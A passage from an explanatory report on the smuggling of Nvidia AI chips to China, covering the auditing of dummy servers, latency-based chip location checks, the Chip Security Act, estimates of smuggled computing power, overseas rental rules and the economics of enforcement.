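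Serial numbers were not a reliable check, because an auditor usually reads them from a sticker that can be moved to another machine. In December 2025, before a visit by a Commerce Department officer, Sun and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and put them on the dummy servers and their boxes. An officer who compared the stickers with Supermicro's records could have found that every number matched. Customs officers would have the same difficulty if exporters had to put serial numbers on their declarations. They could use the numbers to catch careless false declarations, but somebody would still have to check that the right machine was in the crate.

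Switching the machines on is a much better test. A working server can report its own serial number electronically, along with those of its chips, and a replica can't report anything. The auditor does not need to test all 2,107. If a share *f* of the servers is fake and the auditor picks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one fake is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Suppose only one server in ten is fake. Testing 22 of them gives:

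1 − 0.9²² = 0.90, or 90 percent

Testing 44 raises the chance of finding a fake to 99 percent. If all the servers are fake, as prosecutors suggest was the case in some warehouses, one test is enough. Two auditors with a power supply and a laptop could test 44 servers in a day or two. These odds hold only if the auditors choose the boxes themselves, because the host could keep a few real servers to show visitors.

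Even an honest check covers only one day. The real servers can be moved the next morning, and replicas that passed inspection in August can be used again in December. Unannounced visits would help, because the preparations described in the indictment would have been impossible with an hour's warning. But a private auditor needs the customer's permission to enter, and an American officer generally needs the foreign government's cooperation.

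The December visit may have gone less well for the defendants than the August audit. BIS had asked for a hold on shipments four months earlier, so its officer had good reason to be suspicious. Sun allegedly gave the name "Michael", claimed to work for Company-1's law firm and answered the officer's questions. The attempt to pass the inspection gave prosecutors some of their clearest evidence, because surveillance cameras had recorded the work with the hair dryer. Prosecutors later published the pictures. It is not publicly known when investigators obtained the recordings or whether the officer believed "Michael".

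Audits are nevertheless becoming a common response to accusations of smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that a firm involved in another controversy has announced an inventory audit to account for all its restricted chips. The audit's value as evidence will depend on who chooses the machines to inspect and whether the auditors turn them on.

### Estimating where a chip is

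A chip could also help prove its own location by replying to a signal. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply must come from nearby.

Nvidia's recent data-center chips contain a secret digital key, which a customer can use to confirm that a chip is genuine. To check a chip's location, a trusted computer at a known address, called a landmark, sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it. The landmark verifies the signature and measures how long the exchange took. The maximum distance to the chip is:

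distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond (a thousandth of a second). Suppose a landmark in Bangkok gets a valid reply after 4 milliseconds:

200 × 4 ÷ 2 = 400 kilometers

The nearest part of China is about 830 kilometers from Bangkok, so the chip can't be in China. Even a radio link, which is faster than fiber, would only raise the limit to 600 kilometers, based on the speed of light in a vacuum (about 300 kilometers per millisecond).

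The result is a maximum, and the real distance is usually much shorter because cables take detours, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to sign the number. Every extra millisecond adds 100 kilometers to the estimate. The method can therefore often tell one country from another, but it can't identify a building. Using several landmarks in different cities can narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

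How well this works depends on where the buyer is. The table gives rough distances from four cities to the nearest part of mainland China or Hainan, and the shortest time a reply from there could take over fiber.

| Landmark | Distance to China (km) | Fastest reply from China (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Jakarta | 2,700 | 27 |
| Tokyo | 1,100 | 11 |
| Bangkok | 830 | 8.3 |
| Taipei | 170 | 1.7 |

A chip in a Jakarta data center could prove that it was not in China even over a fairly slow connection. Proving this from Taipei is much harder, because the chip's reply has to arrive in less than two milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to sign it. A reply could reach a landmark in the same data center or nearby in that time, but it might not reach one across the island. The Keelung servers were supposed to stay in Taiwan, so this case would have been a demanding test for the method.

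A smuggler can delay a signal but can't speed it up, so a chip in Shenzhen can be made to appear farther from Bangkok than it is, but not closer. Forwarding the question from a computer in Bangkok doesn't help, because the trip to Shenzhen and back takes time. The method would also have exposed the dummy servers, since a replica has no secret key and, unlike a label, a key can't be moved with a hair dryer.

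### Objections to location checks

The main weakness is that a chip can't reply if it is switched off or offline, and some lawful customers, such as banks and military contractors, keep their machines off the public internet on purpose. A slow reply is also ambiguous, because the chip may be in China or may have a bad connection in Thailand. A missing reply could give a seller reason to ask questions, but it isn't proof of smuggling.

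Someone could also extract the secret key from a chip and install it in a computer near the landmark. This is difficult, and the attacker would have to repeat it for every chip. The alleged profit in the Taiwanese case works out at about US$36,000 per chip, so an attack that cost more than that would make the smuggling unprofitable. The cost could fall, especially if somebody found a flaw common to all chips of one model, so the protection of the keys would need regular review.

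Location checks also cannot detect whether a Chinese company is using a chip in Bangkok over the internet. The November 2026 rule restricts such remote use, but enforcing it requires information about the data center's customers.

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained hidden tools for tracking them or shutting them down. Nvidia answered that its chips had no such "backdoors" or "kill switches", and argued that building them in would give hackers a weakness to exploit.

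That argument is strong against a switch that lets an outsider disable a chip, because a hostile government or criminal who obtained it could shut down hospitals and banks. It is weaker against a location check, because signing a random number gives the landmark no control over the chip, and the customer can see every message between the two. Customers would still reveal roughly where their machines are, but anyone who bought them under an end-user statement has already given the seller an address.

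### Nvidia's software and the bills in Congress

In December 2025 Nvidia announced monitoring software that customers can choose to install on their servers. The software reports the chips' condition, power use and location. Nvidia said it would work first with the Blackwell generation, which includes the B300. The company presents the software mainly as a way for data-center operators to keep track of their equipment.

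A smuggler would not install the software. It could still help if sellers required it for large orders, though Nvidia is not known to have done so. If Flying Tiger had agreed to run it, 66 machines should have been reporting from Taiwan before Supermicro made the last delivery. The first two might have reported from there even if the group intended to smuggle the rest. But if the 64 in the second delivery had not reported, Supermicro would have had a reason to keep the final batch, without sending anyone to inspect the machines.

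Members of Congress want to make location checks compulsory. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a version in the House. As introduced, the bill would require advanced chips to have a location-checking mechanism before export, starting 180 days after it became law. Exporters would have to tell BIS promptly if they learned that a chip was not at its declared location or had been tampered with. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring location checks.

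Neither version of the bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. The reporting requirement would probably matter more than the technology at first. At present, a manufacturer that gets no response from a customer's servers can choose whether to investigate, and it may prefer not to know if the customer is about to order more. A reporting requirement would make that harder, although a company that never collected the location data would have little to report.

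The bill would also not affect chips already exported, unless a software update could add the check. Smugglers would refuse the update, so buyers in China could keep using their servers. For those machines, investigators still have to rely on bank records, messages and people like Sun willing to plead guilty.

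## How many chips reached China and how much they matter

If prosecutors are right, 74 of the Keelung servers are now in China, where auditors are unlikely to see them. Each server has eight B300 chips, so those 74 contain 592 chips, and the 56 servers that customs stopped contain another 448.

Prosecutors have not published a chip count, so the figure of eight chips per server has to be inferred from the product's specifications. Supermicro's datasheet (2025) lists eight chips in its B300 server and eight servers, or 64 chips, in a rack. The total would be half as large if the machines contained the GB300, which Nvidia mounts four to a tray, but that name comes from an early press report, not from prosecutors.

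### What 592 chips can do

Researchers compare chips by converting them to H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022, and the usual yardstick is its speed in dense 8-bit calculations, 1,979 trillion operations per second. A B300 performs 4,500 trillion:

4,500 ÷ 1,979 = 2.27 H100-equivalents per B300

| | Servers | B300 chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered to China | 74 | 592 | 1,346 |
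| Stopped in Taiwan | 56 | 448 | 1,019 |
| Whole order | 130 | 1,040 | 2,365 |

The ChinaTalk newsletter article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses a slightly higher rate of 2.5 for the B200, which has the same 8-bit speed on Nvidia's datasheet. That rate would raise the delivered total to 1,480.

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.79 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 for China with the same arithmetic speed. If the 592 chips worked as efficiently, they would need:

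2,790,000 ÷ 1,346 = about 2,070 hours, or 86 days

A single buyer with all 74 servers would therefore need about three months to train a model that was among China's best two years ago. The buyer could not compete with today's largest developers. The American company xAI had roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly 500 times as many as the 74 servers provide.

The servers could do more if they were used to run a finished model for customers. DeepSeek said that on one day in early 2025 it served all its users with an average of about 1,800 H800s, which generated 168 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The 592 B300s could generate about three-quarters as many, or 125 billion a day. That is enough for 25 million people at 5,000 tokens each, or 25,000 AI agents at 5 million each. Newer models are often larger and slower, so these numbers are optimistic.

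Under the US government's November 2026 rule on remote use, a data center provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies if it gives them more than 12 million points of total processing performance. At 54,000 points per B300, the servers delivered in the Keelung shipments have about 32 million, which is significant by that standard.

### Estimates of all smuggled chips

Nobody has counted the AI chips smuggled to China. The three main public estimates use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks plausible values for each unknown number and records the resulting total.

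| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The earliest estimate is by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Among listings that stated the seller's stock, the average was about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for individual cards, which implied about 100,000 H100s in all. Several brokers may have advertised the same chips, and CNAS called the data "patchy and likely unreliable". Its model also used press reports on the number of sellers and how much each sold.

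ChinaTalk used the CNAS median for 2024 and ran a new simulation for 2025. Its median for 2025 was initially 240,000 H100-equivalents. After the American indictment of Supermicro's co-founder became public, ChinaTalk used the new information to raise that estimate by 30 percent, to 312,000.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the total in two ways. The resale estimate multiplied the likely number of Chinese sellers by their likely sales, as CNAS had done, and added an allowance for chips that never pass through a reseller. The diversion estimate started with alleged cases of chips leaving lawful supply chains, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced that figure for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it for undetected cases.

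The adjustment for undetected cases affects the estimated total most. Suppose 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China. If investigators and reporters had found 80 percent of all smuggling, the true total would be about 190,000. At 25 percent, Epoch AI's central assumption, it would be 600,000, and at 10 percent, 1.5 million. Epoch AI based the 25 percent figure partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling.

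The overlap among the three estimates is also weaker evidence than it appears, because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on the CNAS work. A mistake in CNAS's account of the Chinese market would affect all three.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, because a smuggler has to lie to Malaysian customs but has little reason to lie in China, where selling the chips is legal. At the Taiwanese price, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 10,000 servers. But importing countries often record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they were sent, so Malaysian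 servers that went lawfully through a third country could account for part of the gap.

The Keelung servers left Taiwan in 2026, so none of these totals includes them. They equal about 0.2 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate. Its median estimate for 2025 alone is 480,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1,300 a day, so all the servers delivered in the Keelung case would match roughly one day of smuggling at that rate.

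### China's other sources of computing power

ChinaTalk's estimate puts smuggled chips next to the computing power that Chinese companies get in other ways:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
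| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |

The total is about 2.8 million, and a companion article that worked from the needs of Chinese AI models reached nearly the same figure. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's computing power, compared with ChinaTalk's 16 percent, mostly because Epoch AI estimates more smuggling and leaves out rented chips.

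Lawful imports are probably more useful than their share suggests. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because their arithmetic is slow. But the H20 has fast memory, which matters more for running a model than for training one. According to ChinaTalk, it is arguably better than the H100 for running models.

The H200s that Washington began to allow in December 2025 have added little so far. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimated that about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November. A forum post, *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, cites a CNAS estimate that the American cap would permit 900,000. If both numbers are right, China has received less than 5 percent of the cap.

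Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made total. Production counts are fairly reliable because they come largely from company reports, but whether the chips reach their advertised speeds is less certain.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that rents servers in Malaysia can use American chips without importing them. Until November 2026, US rules generally allowed this if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025 are commercially available to rent.

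The distance from China probably doesn't make these chips unsuitable for large training runs. ChinaTalk argues that it does, because signals take too long to travel to China and back, but during training the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside one site. The engineers in China only have to supply the data and collect the finished model. OODA Loop's *Chinese AI companies dodge U.S. chip curbs*, which summarizes a 2025 news report, describes companies that took their data abroad on hard drives to train models this way.

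Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with close ties to China, shows how hard it can be to distinguish renting from smuggling. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented many to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips, according to Grunewald. Nvidia later visited more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

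Whether the missing chips reached China affects the national estimates, because they make up 111,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of allegations. Epoch AI's model allows that none of them did. Nvidia's later statement should lower that estimate somewhat, but the dummy servers in the American case are a reason to ask whether anyone switched on the machines in the extra warehouses.

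Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license if they know that their chips will go to a data center that provides Chinese companies with more than the 12-million-point threshold. In B300s the limit is:

12,000,000 ÷ 54,000 = 222 chips, or about 28 servers

The threshold applies to a single data center or to several that operate as a linked whole, according to Morrison Foerster. It also covers chips already abroad, so an owner who switches from Thai customers to Chinese ones may need a license even though the machines have not moved. Data centers already above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or face restrictions on future purchases. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos to users of online shops and social media.

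The Bureau of Industry and Security will review these applications case by case, whereas an application to ship a B300 to China faces a presumption of denial. A Chinese developer therefore still has a better chance of renting the chips lawfully than of buying them. It could also rent fewer than 222 chips at each of many unconnected sites, which would work for serving customers but would be a poor way to train a large model.

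If strictly enforced, the rule could affect far more computing power than any smuggling case. Halving the number of rented chips would remove about 513,000 H100-equivalents by ChinaTalk's estimate, more than it estimates were smuggled in total through 2025. Some of that demand would probably move to the black market, as happened after Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025. In the following three months, smugglers brought $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China, according to a Financial Times investigation summarized in Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*.

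### Do smuggled chips help Chinese developers?

The doubled price of a B300 server in China is good evidence that smuggled chips are useful, since companies would not pay it if they could buy an equally good domestic chip. One reason for the premium, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, is that Nvidia's software is mature, while the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

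The evidence of who uses the chips is weaker. In November 2026 researchers reported traces of Blackwell chips, such as the B300, in Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). But a developer could leave the same traces by renting Blackwell chips in Malaysia. In October the Israeli security firm Lava identified 32 B300s, enough for four servers, on the network of state-owned China Telecom, but it could not tell where the chips physically were, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

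Chinese financing filings more directly link diverted servers to Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese AI developer that makes the Kimi models. They indicate that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Grunewald noted that Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are accurate, Moonshot depends at least partly on diverted servers.

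Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled to China is about 3 percent of the world's AI chips, so Nvidia's description of smuggling as "a drop in the bucket" is roughly fair globally. But the same chips would be about a third of the computing power located in China, which is the comparison that matters for export controls.

Sceptics also point out that Nvidia does not service smuggled machines. ChinaTalk considers it an open question how well other engineers can repair them. The difficulty grows with the size of the system. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 592 chips would be interrupted once every three or four days. A competent team could handle that, perhaps with a few spare servers for parts.

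Smuggled chips also tend to arrive in small lots. One Chinese seller told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. Hundreds of separate owners cannot easily combine their chips for one large training run, so the national total overstates what smuggling contributes to China's most ambitious models. Lot size matters much less for running trained models for customers. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about one terabyte at 8 bits per parameter, so a buyer can run it on a single B300 server, which has 2.3 terabytes of memory, according to Nvidia.

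The lack of support therefore makes smuggled chips less useful but not worthless, and it matters least for a purchase the size of the Keelung order.

### Do prosecutions raise the cost?

Seizures have to be frequent to make smuggling unprofitable. At the estimated cost of US$312,500 and selling price of US$599,000 per server, the Keelung group would break even if it lost this share of its servers:

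1 − (312,500 ÷ 599,000) = 0.48, or 48 percent

Customs stopped 43 percent of the group's servers, in one of the largest known seizures. Even so, the group could have made a small profit if it had kept the money and avoided arrest. Catching one server in ten would not deter a smuggler who cared only about profit.

Prosecutions add the risk of prison and confiscation, and they make suppliers more careful. This caution may matter more than the punishments. For example, Nvidia's reported cuts to its whitelist would close some smuggling routes that prosecutors had not found.

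People in the industry said in 2025 that smuggling had become harder, according to OODA Loop, which is some evidence that pressure on smugglers works. But Epoch AI's median estimate rose from 169,000 smuggled chips in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025, and their total computing power tripled because the newer chips were also faster. Smuggling may have become harder for each seller while higher demand attracted more sellers. The increase might have been larger without enforcement, though nobody has measured by how much.

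Pursuing large cases offers the best chance of reducing smuggling. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for almost 90 percent of the computing power in Epoch AI's list. If smuggling as a whole is that concentrated, closing one big route could stop more chips than hundreds of small seizures. But the list may look concentrated only because large schemes are easier to find.

### Do the controls help China's chip industry?

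Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reports that Chinese chip production accelerated as the American controls tightened, and that some developers had begun training models on domestic chips. The controls plausibly contributed to this, since a company that cannot buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei instead, and its engineers help improve Huawei's software.

It is harder to show that the controls are the main cause. Beijing was subsidizing the domestic chip industry years before October 2022, and it now also protects that industry from foreign competition. After Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip. The small number of H200 deliveries fits the same pattern. If Washington dropped its controls, Beijing would probably still reserve much of the market for Chinese chips. Meanwhile, American controls on manufacturing equipment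 make those chips more expensive for Chinese factories to produce.

This objection also conflicts with the claim that smuggled chips are of little use. Stopping smuggled chips can increase demand for Huawei's only if buyers would otherwise have used the smuggled ones. If smuggled servers barely work, enforcement does little to hurt Chinese developers or help Huawei. Their high price suggests that they work well, in which case enforcement somewhat hurts Chinese developers and somewhat helps Huawei. The question is then whether delaying Chinese AI now is worth a stronger Chinese supplier later.

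### Why seizures don't reveal the trend

The number of seizures depends on how much people smuggle and on how hard officials look. With made-up numbers:

Year 1: 10,000 servers smuggled × 2 percent caught = 200 seized

Year 2: 5,000 servers smuggled × 8 percent caught = 400 seized

Seizures doubled while smuggling fell by half. The reverse can also happen, and a government that stops looking will report excellent results.

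Malaysia, for example, increased its enforcement effort in 2025, when it introduced permits for shipments of American AI chips under pressure from Washington. In October 2026 its officials intercepted servers worth $12.2 million that had been declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Two years earlier, an identical shipment might have passed without anyone recording an offense. If Taiwan adds AI servers to its control list, its prosecutions will probably rise too, because it will have a new crime to prosecute.

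Prosecutions also lag behind the sales. The American indictment of March 2026 concerned sales in 2024 and 2025, so a graph of indictments by year would show a jump after the sales had taken place. Because one case can be worth billions of dollars, the total for any year depends heavily on whether a large case became public.

The research group C4ADS (2026) identified 50 diverted shipments of Nvidia chips worth about $13.4 million, all from 2023 to 2025. That is about half a percent of what the buyer in the American case spent on servers. C4ADS wrote that its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume, because it had a six-month window of government records and counted only chips named in the documents.

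Prices in China would be a better guide to the trend, especially when combined with the number of chips for sale. If the premium rises while sellers' stock falls, supply has probably tightened, but if the premium and stock both rise, demand may have grown. Repeating the comparison of Chinese and Malaysian trade records each year would also help, though smugglers could change routes. Customs services could measure the trend more directly by opening a small random sample of server shipments every year and checking a few months later whether the declared buyer still had the machines.
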